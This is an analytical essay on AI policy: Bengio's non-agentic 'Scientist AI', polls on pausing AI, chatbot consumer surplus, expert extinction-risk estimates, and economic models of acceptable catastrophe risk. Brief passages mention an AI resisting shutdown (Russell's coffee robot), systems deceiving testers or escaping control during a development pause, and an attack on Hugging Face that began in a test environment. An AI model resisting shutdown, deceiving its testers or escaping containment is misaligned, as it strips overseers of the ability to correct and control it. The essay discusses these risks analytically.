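Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, favors AI that is general but not autonomous. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks: Can Scientist AI Offer a Safer Path?* (2025), he and his colleagues describe a system designed to understand the world without pursuing goals in it. One part generates theories that could explain the data. Another answers questions by weighing all the plausible theories rather than relying only on the best one.

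Suppose a laboratory asks how likely a planned experiment is to release a dangerous microbe. A theory with 70% of the weight puts the chance at 1%, and a rival theory with 30% of the weight puts it at 40%. Scientist AI would combine them and answer 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 40% = 12.7%, whereas a system that used only the leading theory would answer 1%. The higher estimate would presumably lead the laboratory to reconsider the experiment. Bengio and colleagues want to use the same calculation to supervise agents by blocking any action whose estimated chance of harm is too high.

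Scientist AI would have no goals, so it would gain nothing by staying on and would lack the reason Russell's coffee robot had to resist being switched off. But a person could still ask it for a plan to seize power and carry out that plan, or connect it to software that acts on its answers automatically. Bengio's team described a design rather than a finished system, and it may be difficult to train a very capable model without accidentally giving it goals.

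Critics of both proposals reply that the largest gains require general systems that act on their own. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that an AI that can choose its own experiments learns more than one that waits for data, and that a business that lets AI act will outpace one that makes it wait for a person to approve each step. Amodei's forecast also depends on AI acting on its own, because he envisions it running entire biology research projects, not just analysing data.

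The software studies suggest the critics are right about the pressure to hand work over to AI. When AI sped up the writing of code, human review became the slow part, and the company that He and colleagues studied gave much of the reviewing to AI within months. Its staff had too many pull requests to read, which was reason enough whether or not they believed in autonomous machines.

But the speed of a fully autonomous system matters less when steps other than human approval are slow. A drug trial that lasts a year will take that long whether a person or an agent designed it, and a scientist who spends a week checking the plan delays the result by about 2%. Keeping people in charge of each step might therefore slow progress less in medicine, where the hopes for advanced AI are highest, than in software. The exception is the search for discoveries like CRISPR, where an AI that never has to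 wait for people could try many more ideas. Nobody knows how many of those discoveries a good question-answering system would also have found.

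## Do people want a world without AI, and how can that be measured?

Researchers can count the extra cancers that AI finds, but that doesn't show whether people would give up such benefits to be rid of the dangers. To find out, pollsters ask people, and economists offer them money to go without AI. The results seem contradictory. Most Americans tell pollsters they want AI to slow down or stop, and more than half call it bad for society. Yet the average American who uses chatbots would want more than $100 to go without them for a month.

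### Stop, pause or slow down

Teslo describes a survey, published by the polling firm Blue Rose Research in November 2026, in which 58% of just over 2,000 American adults said they would push a button to stop AI from advancing. Of the recent polls, this one comes closest to measuring support for a world without advanced AI, although the button would leave the systems of 2026 in use.

In September, Quinnipiac University asked Americans to choose among four options for what AI companies should do. Some 47% chose slowing down, and 30% chose stopping the development of powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports on a CBS News/YouGov poll of 2,051 adults, taken between 16 and 18 September, in which Americans also wanted to slow AI down and very few wanted to stop it.

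Opposition may have grown a little by November, but the difference in answer options probably explains more of the gap. People who want AI to slow down can't say so when their only choice is whether to press a button that stops it. If 60% of those who chose "slow down" in the Quinnipiac poll would press the button when given no milder option, that would be enough to produce the higher figure (30 + 0.6 × 47 ≈ 58).

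The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found in one survey that nearly three-quarters of American adults supported slow, heavily regulated development and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove their systems safe. Those shares add up to well over 100%, so at least a third of people must have supported both. Many people seem to treat "slow" and "pause" as two ways of asking for more caution, so it would be a mistake to add up the supporters of each as if they were separate groups.

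Some pollsters also include arguments in the answers they offer. Public First's poll for Politico let people say that AI is already "good enough" and that development should pause to reduce risks, or that it should continue because more advanced AI could bring significant benefits. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 48% of Americans chose the pause and 31% chose to continue. Neither answer fully fits someone who is frightened of AI but thinks it is nowhere near good enough.

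Public First asked the same question in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain, with more than 2,000 people in each country. Support for a pause ranged from 45.1% to 50.8%, and support for continuing from 30.6% to 39.8%, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026). Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* adds that support for a pause was highest in Britain and lowest in Germany, and that majorities in several countries would accept falling behind others if it made AI safer. The wariness therefore extends beyond the United States, though it may be limited to rich Western countries. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* cites an Ipsos survey in which 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans.

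The largest majorities come from questions that make caution easy to choose. In Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, eight in ten American voters preferred careful development to rapid development that would keep the country ahead of rivals such as China. Stopping development was not an option, and few people oppose being careful. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports a Data for Progress poll on a bill to pause advanced AI until a new regulator had set rules, and to permanently ban superintelligence. Respondents had to accept or reject both measures together, so the 68% in favor may include people who wanted only one.

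Questions about superintelligence alone give lower figures. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of American voters oppose companies building superintelligence. In the Blue Rose survey, 45% wanted no superintelligent AI agents to exist. That is odd beside the 58% who would press the button, because permanently stopping AI's progress would presumably rule out such agents too. Some people probably thought of the button as a pause.

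Two other polls measured opinion on the pace of AI development. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 55% thought slowing down would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. Most of the others weren't sure. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% at about the right speed and 8% too slowly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

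| Pollster | Date of poll or release | Sample | What people agreed to | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | December 2025 | 1,001 US voters | Develop AI carefully, not rapidly | about 80% |
| Data for Progress | September 2026 | Over 1,300 likely US voters | Pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | 68% |
| AP-NORC | October 2026 | US adults | AI is developing too fast | 64% |
| Blue Rose Research | November 2026 | Just over 2,000 US adults | Push a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% |
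| Reuters/Ipsos | September 2026 | 1,277 US adults | Slowing down would be a good thing | 55% |
| Public First | September 2026 | 2,064 US adults | AI is good enough, so pause | 48% |
| Quinnipiac University | September 2026 | US adults | Slow down (one of four options) | 47% |
| Quinnipiac University | September 2026 | US adults | Stop until safety can be evaluated (one of four options) | 30% |

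The sampling error in polls of this size is usually two to four percentage points, far too small to explain the gap between 30% and 58%. The safest conclusion is that a clear majority of Americans want AI developed more slowly. Whether a majority want it to stop depends on the question, and none of these questions required people to consider what enforcing a stop would involve.

### Good for me, bad for society

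In an October 2026 ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 57% of respondents said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. In the same poll, 50% said AI was good for them personally and 49% said it was bad.

Gallup's answers were much less decisive because it let people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 52% chose that answer, 39% thought AI did more harm and 9% thought it did more good. If about a third of that 52% leaned towards "bad" and the rest towards "good", forcing them to choose would give almost exactly the ABC result. A journalist could therefore accurately report either that most Americans think AI is bad or that most don't, depending on the poll.

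The trend also depends on the starting year. Gallup's 39% is up from 31% in 2025 but slightly below the 40% in 2023. Views changed more among adults aged 18 to 29, where the share who saw more harm rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. In March, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, 11 points more than a year earlier (Birnbaum, 2026, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*). By late September the figure was 53%. The attack on Hugging Face and the public warnings from AI executives came between those dates, so they don't seem to have changed people's view of AI in daily life.

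A year before the ABC poll, Fox News' *How do voters feel about AI?* had already found a gap between personal and social verdicts. In November 2025, 50% of voters called AI good in day-to-day life, but only 37% called it good for society. People may be more pessimistic about other people than about themselves, as Americans seem to be when Pew asks about AI and relationships. But the gap would also appear if each person gained from using AI and lost from everybody else's use of it. For example, a student may be glad that AI helps with her essay but sorry that it helps her classmates too. Polls can't distinguish these explanations, but some of the experiments described below can.

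### What people fear and what they hope for

Jobs come up in almost every poll. Gallup found that 79% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press he could picture self-driving trucks running on the motorway day and night.

In the ABC poll, 73% of people saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, and 62% that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without it. A third saw a high risk of human extinction. About as many (34%) saw a big chance of AI making everyday tasks easier, which is surprisingly low given that chatbots already do this.

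Those answers are about danger and loss of control. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten adults want the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control, and about as many want it to prioritize protecting workers. But in Quinnipiac's September poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own. Pollsters pay less attention to loss of human contact, though one person in the AP-NORC poll volunteered that overuse of AI could lead to a lack of personal connections.

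The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports what effects Americans expected AI to have in 13 areas over the next ten years, based on two surveys of about 1,300 people each. Medical research was the only area where more people expected good effects (57%) than bad (16%). Privacy came last, with 6% expecting good effects and 69% bad.

The center also compared people who had not used AI in the past month with people who had used it many times or almost every day:

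| Area | Non-users: good / bad effect | Heavy users: good / bad effect |
|---|---|---|
| Medical research | 31% / 27% | 72% / 10% |
| Education and skills | 14% / 49% | 44% / 31% |
| Children's safety online | 9% / 66% | 13% / 55% |
| Jobs | 7% / 58% | 16% / 57% |
| Privacy | 6% / 68% | 7% / 69% |

Heavy users of AI were far more hopeful than non-users about medicine and education, but nearly as worried about jobs and privacy. This doesn't show that using AI makes people hopeful, since hopeful people are more likely to use it. But the similar level of worry is evidence against the idea that people fear AI mainly because they haven't tried it.

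### What chatbots are worth to their users

People give up nothing when they answer a poll, so their answers can't show how much they care. Economists prefer to ask what people would give up. Consumer surplus is the value users get from a product beyond what they pay for it. Someone who buys a book for $20 and would have paid up to $30 has a surplus of $10. Most people pay nothing for chatbots, so sales figures leave out most of their value.

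Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, surveyed 1,908 American users in March. They asked each person whether they would give up all AI tools like ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Copilot for one month, starting the next morning, in exchange for a sum of money. Each person saw one sum, drawn at random from seven between $1 and $500, and answered yes or no, which is easier than naming a price. The researchers then fitted a curve to the share who refused at each sum.

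The average comes from adding up the share who would refuse at every dollar from zero to $500. A user who would accept $50 but nothing less refuses each of the first 50 dollars, and so contributes $50. The result was a mean of $124.50 a month, up from $98 in July 2025. Multiplying by 115.3 million users and 12 months gives the yearly total:

$124.50 × 115.3 million × 12 ≈ $172 billion

Consumers around the world spent only about $14 billion on these tools in 2025, so on this estimate users keep most of the value.

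The median user, however, would accept about $11 to give up chatbots for a month. A few users who value chatbots highly can raise the mean to more than ten times the median. Suppose that out of ten users, six would accept $10, two would want $100 and two would want $500. The median is $10 but the mean is $126, and the two highest answers make up nearly 80% of the total. The median has risen quickly. It was 52 cents in a small survey in December 2024 and about $2 or $3 (the paper gives both figures) in July 2025.

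The cap may also make the estimate too low, because about 12% of respondents refused even $500 and the calculation counts them as if $500 would have been enough. If all of them wanted $1,000, the mean would rise by $60 and the yearly total would be about $255 billion. On the other hand, the offer was hypothetical. People may refuse an imaginary $500 more readily than $500 in cash, and some may have refused because they found the offer strange. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but argue that it should affect both years alike, which makes the increase more trustworthy than the level.

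They also asked how much people would have to be paid to give up chatbots, rather than how much they would pay to get them. That question is standard for something people already have, but it generally gives higher figures.

The method omits much that affects whether the world is better off, including AI companies' profits, the effect on the pace of scientific discovery, and any gain or loss of skill that users don't notice. The total covers only users aged 18 to 64. It doesn't count losses to people who never use AI, such as an illustrator who has lost her customers to it. It also doesn't cover the danger from systems that don't exist yet, since a user who goes without ChatGPT for a month doesn't make superintelligence any less likely. The $172 billion is a reasonable rough estimate of what present chatbots are worth to their users, each considered separately.

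### Paying to be rid of something you use

Each user in that survey considered giving up AI while everyone else kept it. The value people place on some products depends heavily on whether others keep using them. A teenager who quits a popular app while her friends stay misses the jokes and party invitations, so she values the app highly. If all her friends quit too, she would miss much less.

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) tested American college students for what they call a product market trap, in which a product's active users would prefer it not to exist. In *Product market traps in social media*, they report that students who used TikTok would pay an average of $55 for four weeks of access, so by the usual measure TikTok was making them better off. But the same users would pay an average of $24 to have TikTok switched off for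 everyone on campus, including themselves. With non-users included, the average was $43. The choices involved real money, which makes them more credible than a poll.

Both results make sense if being left out is unpleasant. Users value having TikTok when everyone else has it at $55 more than being without it while others have it, but at $24 less than a campus where nobody has it. Being without it while others have it is therefore about $79 worse than a campus with no TikTok. Most of the product's apparent value came from not being left out. Fear of missing out was also the most common reason users gave for using something they wished didn't exist.

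Some of the $124.50 for chatbots must reflect that kind of disadvantage, because nearly half the users in the survey used AI for work. An applicant whose rivals all polish their letters with ChatGPT needs it just to keep up. But looking things up was the most common use, and someone who asks a chatbot how long to boil an egg gains nothing if other people don't know. People can also benefit from other people's use of AI, for instance when it helps their doctor. The trap is probably weaker for chatbots than for TikTok, though that is a guess.

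Even a weak trap could matter for a vote, because a majority of users could want chatbots gone while the total dollar value of chatbots was large and positive. Suppose being the only one without chatbots costs every user $12 a month. Subtracting that would lower the mean value only to $112.50, but it would turn the median user's $11 into a small loss, so just over half of users would prefer that nobody had chatbots.

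### Parents who buy AI and would ban it

In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (2025), Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues looked for a trap in education. In their main experiment, 993 American parents of teenagers each stated the most they would pay for a $60, three-month premium AI subscription for their child if 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI.

One parent in every hundred got a real prize, either the subscription or cash. The researchers drew a cash bonus at random. If it was lower than the amount the parent had stated, the parent got the subscription. Otherwise, the parent got the cash. A parent who values the subscription at $25 therefore does best by saying $25. If she says $10 and the bonus is $15, she gets $15 instead of a subscription she values at $25. About half of the parents failed a question about these confusing rules and could not continue, so the results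 describe only the half who understood them.

Parents would pay over 60% more when 80% of other teenagers used AI than when 20% did. The difference was about $11.

The researchers also warned some parents, chosen at random, about the lower test scores that Bastani and colleagues had found among Turkish students who practised with an ordinary chatbot. These parents became much more pessimistic about how AI affects thinking skills, but they would still pay about as much for the subscription as the other parents. However, 57% of them said they would prefer that no student was allowed to use AI tools and that students learned as they used to, compared with 44% of the parents who weren't warned.

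It may be rational for parents to favour a ban on AI and still let their teenagers use it. A parent who refuses to buy AI puts her own child at a disadvantage in this year's grades without changing anything for other children. A ban would spare her that choice. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked parents why they favoured a ban and still let their teenager use AI, the most common kind of answer, given by about a fifth, was that the child would otherwise fall behind.

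Parents might instead have taken other families' use as a sign that AI works well. If so, they should have been less keen on a ban when more teenagers used AI. Follow-up experiments found no such effect, and no significant change in how good parents thought the product was. One experiment had only 200 participants and could easily have missed a moderate effect, but another with 674 gave the same result.

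All parents in the main experiment had also read that AI improves performance on writing and language tasks. In a second experiment, with 999 parents and no mention of those benefits, the warning reduced demand somewhat more. Parents therefore respond somewhat to risk, but they seem to respond less when reminded of what other children are gaining from AI.

This is the best evidence so far that part of AI's popularity is a trap. It is weaker than the TikTok evidence in one respect, because parents could say yes to a ban without giving up money or anything else. Also, only a minority of parents supported a ban when they weren't given the warning.

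### A test for AI as a whole

Nobody seems to have run such a test for AI as a whole. The Blue Rose button would apply to everyone, but pressing it cost people nothing. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did ask for a price, but only for giving up AI while everyone else kept it. A proper test would ask people how much they would pay, or want to be paid, for everyone to be without advanced AI.

A university could run a small version by offering to block chatbots on campus for a term if students' bids favoured it, and holding students to their bids. That would show whether chatbots are a trap for students, though students would know when they bid that some of them would get round the block with their phones.

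A test for the whole world would be harder. No experimenter can credibly offer to remove AI from the world, so the answers would again be hypothetical. Nobody has experienced superintelligence the way students have experienced TikTok, so people's prices for avoiding it would mostly reflect their guesses about the risk. Prices also give more weight to the rich, who can bid more for the same thing, and leave out future generations, who can't bid.

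### Are people only attached to what they have?

People tend to prefer what they already have. In *The Endowment Effect and Evidence of Nonreversible Indifference Curves* (1989), the economist Jack Knetsch gave some students a mug and others a chocolate bar, then let them swap. About 90% of each group kept what they had been given, too many to be explained by students happening to receive the item they already preferred. The same attachment could affect opinions about AI, so someone who wants neither to lose ChatGPT nor to get anything more powerful may just be used to the AI of 2026.

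In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to check for bias towards the status quo. When someone thinks it would be bad to increase something, the test is whether they also think it would be bad to decrease it. If so, they are claiming that the present amount is about the best one, and they owe a reason. Without one, we should suspect bias. Bostrom and Ord applied the test to human intelligence. Many people object to raising it by technical means and would also object to lowering it, but few can explain why the present average should be ideal.

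For AI, the amount in question is how capable the best systems are. Someone who would press the Blue Rose button thinks an increase would be bad. If they would also refuse to go back to the systems of 2021, before ChatGPT, they have to explain what is special about 2026. People who tell Public First that AI is "good enough" are particularly open to the suspicion that they are attached to whatever level exists now, because they might have said the same of the weaker systems of 2023 and might say it again in 2029. A pollster could check by asking a random half of a sample about freezing AI at today's level and the other half about returning it to the level of three years ago. If far more people wanted the freeze, attachment to the present would be one likely explanation, though people might also have learned to rely on the newer systems.

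The parents who would ban AI for students easily pass the test, because they want to return to an earlier situation rather than keep the current one. So do the TikTok users who would pay to be rid of the app. Some of them may be nostalgic, since the question to parents mentioned how students "used to" learn, but nostalgia is a different mistake from favoring the way things are now.

People who say AI is developing too fast also pass the test if it concerns speed, because they want to change the status quo of rapid progress. Only the 27% who told AP-NORC that the speed was about right need to explain why it shouldn't be higher or lower.

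Bostrom and Ord accept that some people have good reasons to favour the present level. Change can be expensive, for example when people whose jobs disappear need retraining, and it can be risky. Someone may think that the systems of 2026 can't escape human control, that much stronger ones might, and that such an escape would be permanent. They can then oppose going forward because of the danger, and going back because they would lose something useful and gain little safety. This isn't bias, provided the danger does rise sharply somewhere above today's level.

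Bostrom and Ord have a second version of the test for people who give the disruption caused by change as their reason. Suppose a fault slowly spread through the world's computer chips and made every AI system less capable. Engineers could compensate with better software, so that doctors and programmers kept the AI they were used to. Many people who now want AI to stop would presumably approve of this. If the chips were repaired some years later, with the better software still installed, AI would become more capable than it was in 2026. Should the engineers delete the software to prevent this?

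Someone who says no has accepted more capable AI than he has now, so it is hard to see why he should object to getting it in the ordinary way. Someone who says yes would be going to some trouble to avoid an improvement, so he can't be defending what he is used to for its own sake. If his reason is that more capable systems might kill people or escape human control, the test doesn't count against his view, but he needs some idea of how likely that is.

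## How much risk of catastrophe could the benefits justify?

Researchers' estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe range from less than 0.01% to more than 95%. Weighing that chance against longer lives and greater wealth also requires knowing the highest risk those benefits could justify. A few philosophers and economists have tried to calculate that limit, and their answers range from about 0.001% to 97%.

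### What probabilities do experts give?

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in late 2023. The respondents were 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences, about 15% of those invited. Some estimated the chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and their median was 5%. Others estimated the chance that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. The narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one, so the answers seem to depend a good deal on the wording.

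The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023) reports lower estimates from a 2022 tournament, in which experts and superforecasters spent months making forecasts and debating them. Superforecasters are people with excellent records at predicting events a year or two ahead. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would make humanity extinct by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The superforecasters also expected an AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, but this happened in 2025. People can underestimate how fast AI will improve, though, and still be right about how dangerous it is.

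*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) cites a more recent forecast from Metaculus, a website where anyone can make predictions. In March 2026 its users put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% on average, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points. The users may lean towards optimism because they can't earn points for correctly predicting human extinction.

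| Who | Estimate of catastrophe from AI |
|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | below 0.01% |
| Superforecasters (median, extinction by 2100) | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament (median) | 3% |
| Metaculus users (extinction or near-extinction by 2100) | about 3% |
| AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts (median) | 5% or 10% |
| Toby Ord (existential catastrophe within a century) | 10% |
| Dario Amodei | 10% to 25% |
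| Yoshua Bengio | 20% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 50% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | above 95% |

Apart from Ord's, the figures for named people come from a list kept by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development. Most are remarks from interviews, with no method that anyone could check. Hinton has also said 10% to 20%.

### Why do the estimates differ so much?

Some of these people were answering different questions. Extinction by 2100 is less likely than extinction at any time, and both are less likely than a catastrophe defined as either extinction or permanent disempowerment.

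Small differences of opinion also add up. Growiec and Prettner split the probability into four parts. AI that beats people at every economically valuable task has to arrive (p₁), and it has to take over the most important decisions (p₂). Then either its goals are wrong from the start (p₃), or they start out right, go wrong later and can't be corrected (p₄). The total is

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

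If all four are 50%, the total is 19%. At 30% each it is about 5%, and at 70% each it is about 45%. Two people who disagree only moderately about each part can therefore reach totals that differ almost tenfold.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the source of such disagreements in 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast, whose guests include many AI researchers. They used language models to break each guest's argument into premises and find where optimists and pessimists about existential risk first disagree. About 40% of these points of disagreement concerned what causes what, 26% were forecasts, 19% concerned present facts and 11% concerned values. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, both regard extinction as unacceptable, but disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people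 could recover from a failure.

Guests on one podcast aren't a fair sample of experts. But the Forecasting Research Institute came to a similar conclusion in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), after 11 people who were worried about AI spent about two months discussing it with 11 sceptics. The worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' stayed at about 0.1%.

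Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire because many houses have burned down. There is no record of civilisations that built superintelligence, so bad guesses about AI can't be corrected in the same way. The estimates are decent evidence that many informed people don't consider the risk negligible, but very poor evidence about whether it is 1% or 30%.

### Bostrom's 97%

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out what risk would be worth taking if only the people alive today counted. He compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient with severe heart disease, who will die fairly soon without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

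His simplest model has two options, which are to launch superintelligence now or never. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes, medicine would hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average (1 / 0.0007). If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy when

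(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

Nearly all of that result comes from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised the average from 40 years to only 60, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. Even Amodei's hope that AI might double the human lifespan would leave the average person with about 113 more years. Bostrom also lets life become better as well as longer, which raises the threshold most when the gain in years is small:

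| Average years left after a successful launch | Break-even risk | Break-even risk if each year is also twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 11% | 56% |
| 60 | 33% | 67% |
| 113 | 65% | 82% |
| 1,400 | 97% | 99% |

Bostrom has told critics that the 97% risk figure marks only the point where life expectancy breaks even and that it would be misleading to read more into it, although he headed his table of thresholds "Acceptable AI-risk". The model gives the thousandth extra year the same weight as the first, which few people would do. Bostrom points out that most people would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once.

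### When is it worth waiting?

Bostrom also models a delay, since few people propose either launching superintelligence tomorrow or never launching it. Waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer, but people keep dying of other causes. People alive today have 40 years left on average, so about 2.5% of them die each year.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe starts at 50% and research removes 5% of the remaining risk each year. Waiting one year cuts the risk to 47.5%, a gain of 2.5 percentage points. During that year 2.5% of people die, but a launch would have killed them anyway in half of all cases, so the loss is only about 1.25 points and waiting is clearly better. As the risk falls, each further year removes less of it, and the people who die waiting would have been more likely to survive a launch. The gain and the loss become equal after roughly nine years, when the risk has fallen to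 about 32%.

In general, it pays to wait until the risk has fallen to

P* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is today's yearly death rate (0.025), m₁ is the death rate after a successful launch (0.0007) and r is the rate at which research reduces the risk. Bostrom's formula gives these results:

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Risk at which waiting stops paying | Best wait if risk starts at 20% | Best wait if it starts at 50% | Best wait if it starts at 80% |
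|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14 years |
| 5% | 32% | none | 9 years | 18 years |
| 20% | 10% | 3 years | 7 years | 9 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 4 years | 5 years |

Waits are short when research is very fast, because it is soon finished, and when it is very slow, because people would die waiting for little improvement. They are longest when research moves at a moderate speed.

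These waits also depend on a successful launch giving people 1,400 years. If it gave them 60 years instead, and the risk again started at 50% and fell by 5% a year, the best wait would be about 30 years rather than nine, and the risk at launch would be 11% rather than 32%. A medical breakthrough without superintelligence would also lengthen the best wait, because fewer people would die during it. Bostrom accepts this but doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is. That is a serious gap, because his argument depends on how many people die waiting.

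He adds that caring less about the distant future favours a later launch, unless life after the launch would be much better, in which case it favours an earlier one. Valuing each extra year of life less than the last also favours a somewhat later launch.

Safety research may not progress at a steady rate, and this is the complication that matters most for policy. Bostrom expects it to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of AGI but before they release it widely, because they can then test the actual system and use it to help with the research. So for many starting assumptions, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years. If developers have good safety tests, it would be even better to base the length of the pause on the results. This plan is plausible if the system stays contained during the pause and doesn't deceive its testers.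 The attack on Hugging Face began inside a test environment, so the pause could be one of the most dangerous periods.

### How much is extra wealth worth?

While Bostrom counts years of life, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, starts with what people can consume. In his simple model, AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance of ending humanity each year it runs. Jones says he made up the 1% figure.

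To compare the risk with the gain, Jones uses a standard estimate that a year of life is worth about $250,000 to an average American, who consumes about $40,000 a year. A year of life is therefore worth about six years' consumption, so a 1% chance of extinction is about as bad as a 6% fall in consumption. A 10% gain outweighs that loss. If the yearly risk is 2%, the equivalent loss is 12%, which exceeds the gain, and society should never start using the AI.

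If it does start, it should stop at some point, because richer people get less from another dollar and have more to lose by dying. With a 1% yearly risk, the time to stop is when a year of life has come to be worth ten years' consumption. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number called the coefficient of relative risk aversion (γ):

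| γ | What a further doubling of consumption adds | Years to run AI | Growth in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | As much as the last doubling | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | Half as much as the last | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | A quarter as much as the last | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

In *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), Jones calls it surprising that people with a risk aversion of γ = 1 would accept a one-in-three chance of killing everyone. The same people would accept no risk at all if the danger were 2% a year, so a small change in the assumed annual risk reverses the decision.

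When γ is 2, no amount of wealth can justify a large risk. On Jones's scale the average American's well-being is now 6, and infinite consumption would raise it only to 7. According to Markus Academy (2023), a summary of a talk Jones gave at Princeton, the highest tolerable risk in a single gamble of this kind is one minus the ratio of well-being without AI to well-being with it. For infinite consumption, that is 1 − 6/7, or about 14%. This limit would be lower if the economy would have grown without AI.

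Longer life can justify more risk than greater wealth can, because an extra year is worth about as much as the year one might lose. If AI doubled a person's remaining years from 40 to 80 and did nothing else, the same rule would allow a risk of 50%. Adding infinite wealth would raise this only to 1 − (6 × 40)/(7 × 80), or 57%. In a fuller model, Jones also finds that even people who get little from extra consumption may tolerate large existential risks if AI lowers death rates.

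### A much stricter answer

Growiec and Prettner leave out longer lives and ask what risk an imaginary planner, acting for all humanity, would accept for faster growth alone. In their main example, AI raises growth from 1.75% a year to 30%, and the planner discounts the future by 3% a year. With γ = 1 the planner would accept a 45% chance of immediate extinction. With γ = 1.5, which they consider realistic, the limit is 0.28%, and with γ = 2 it is about 0.001%. (Their text gives the middle figure as 0.0028%, but the number in their table is a proportion, not a percentage.)

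The two lower limits are far below anything in Jones's model, mainly because of the starting level of consumption. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption relative to the minimum a person needs to survive. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum, as if someone who spends $47,000 a year could survive on $1 a year. People that far above subsistence have almost nothing left to gain from growth. If today's consumption were 50 times the minimum, the limit for γ = 1.5 would rise from 0.28% to about 9%.

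Oddly, the same planner who refuses a 0.3% chance of immediate extinction would accept certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after AI took over. This is because, at their discount rate of 3% a year, well-being 196 years from now counts only 0.28% as much as well-being today.

Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. That seems right even if their exact limits are wrong, because cutting the risk of extinction by a few percentage points would be worth a great deal in any of these models.

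### Do future generations count?

Bostrom's 2026 paper takes a person-affecting view, so extinction counts only as the early death of about eight billion people. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he took an impersonal view, which also counts everyone who might ever live, and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. A civilisation that spread through space could last for billions of years, and one per cent of a billion years is 10 million. He therefore argued that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

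His two papers are consistent. The earlier one already noted that anyone who cares only about people alive today should give more weight to speed, and the later one leaves the impersonal view for future work.

On an impersonal view, a delay does little harm unless something else destroys humanity in the meantime. If the yearly chance of that is 0.1%, then 0.1% can replace the 2.5% death rate in the delay model. If the risk from AI starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, this change lengthens the best wait from nine years to about 64 and lowers the risk at launch from 32% to 2%. About four-fifths of the people alive today would die during that wait.

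Some philosophers defend the person-affecting view on the grounds that nobody is worse off for never having existed. Its defenders also point out that governments spend far more on present citizens than on distant generations. But a government can care less about future people and still care whether there are any.

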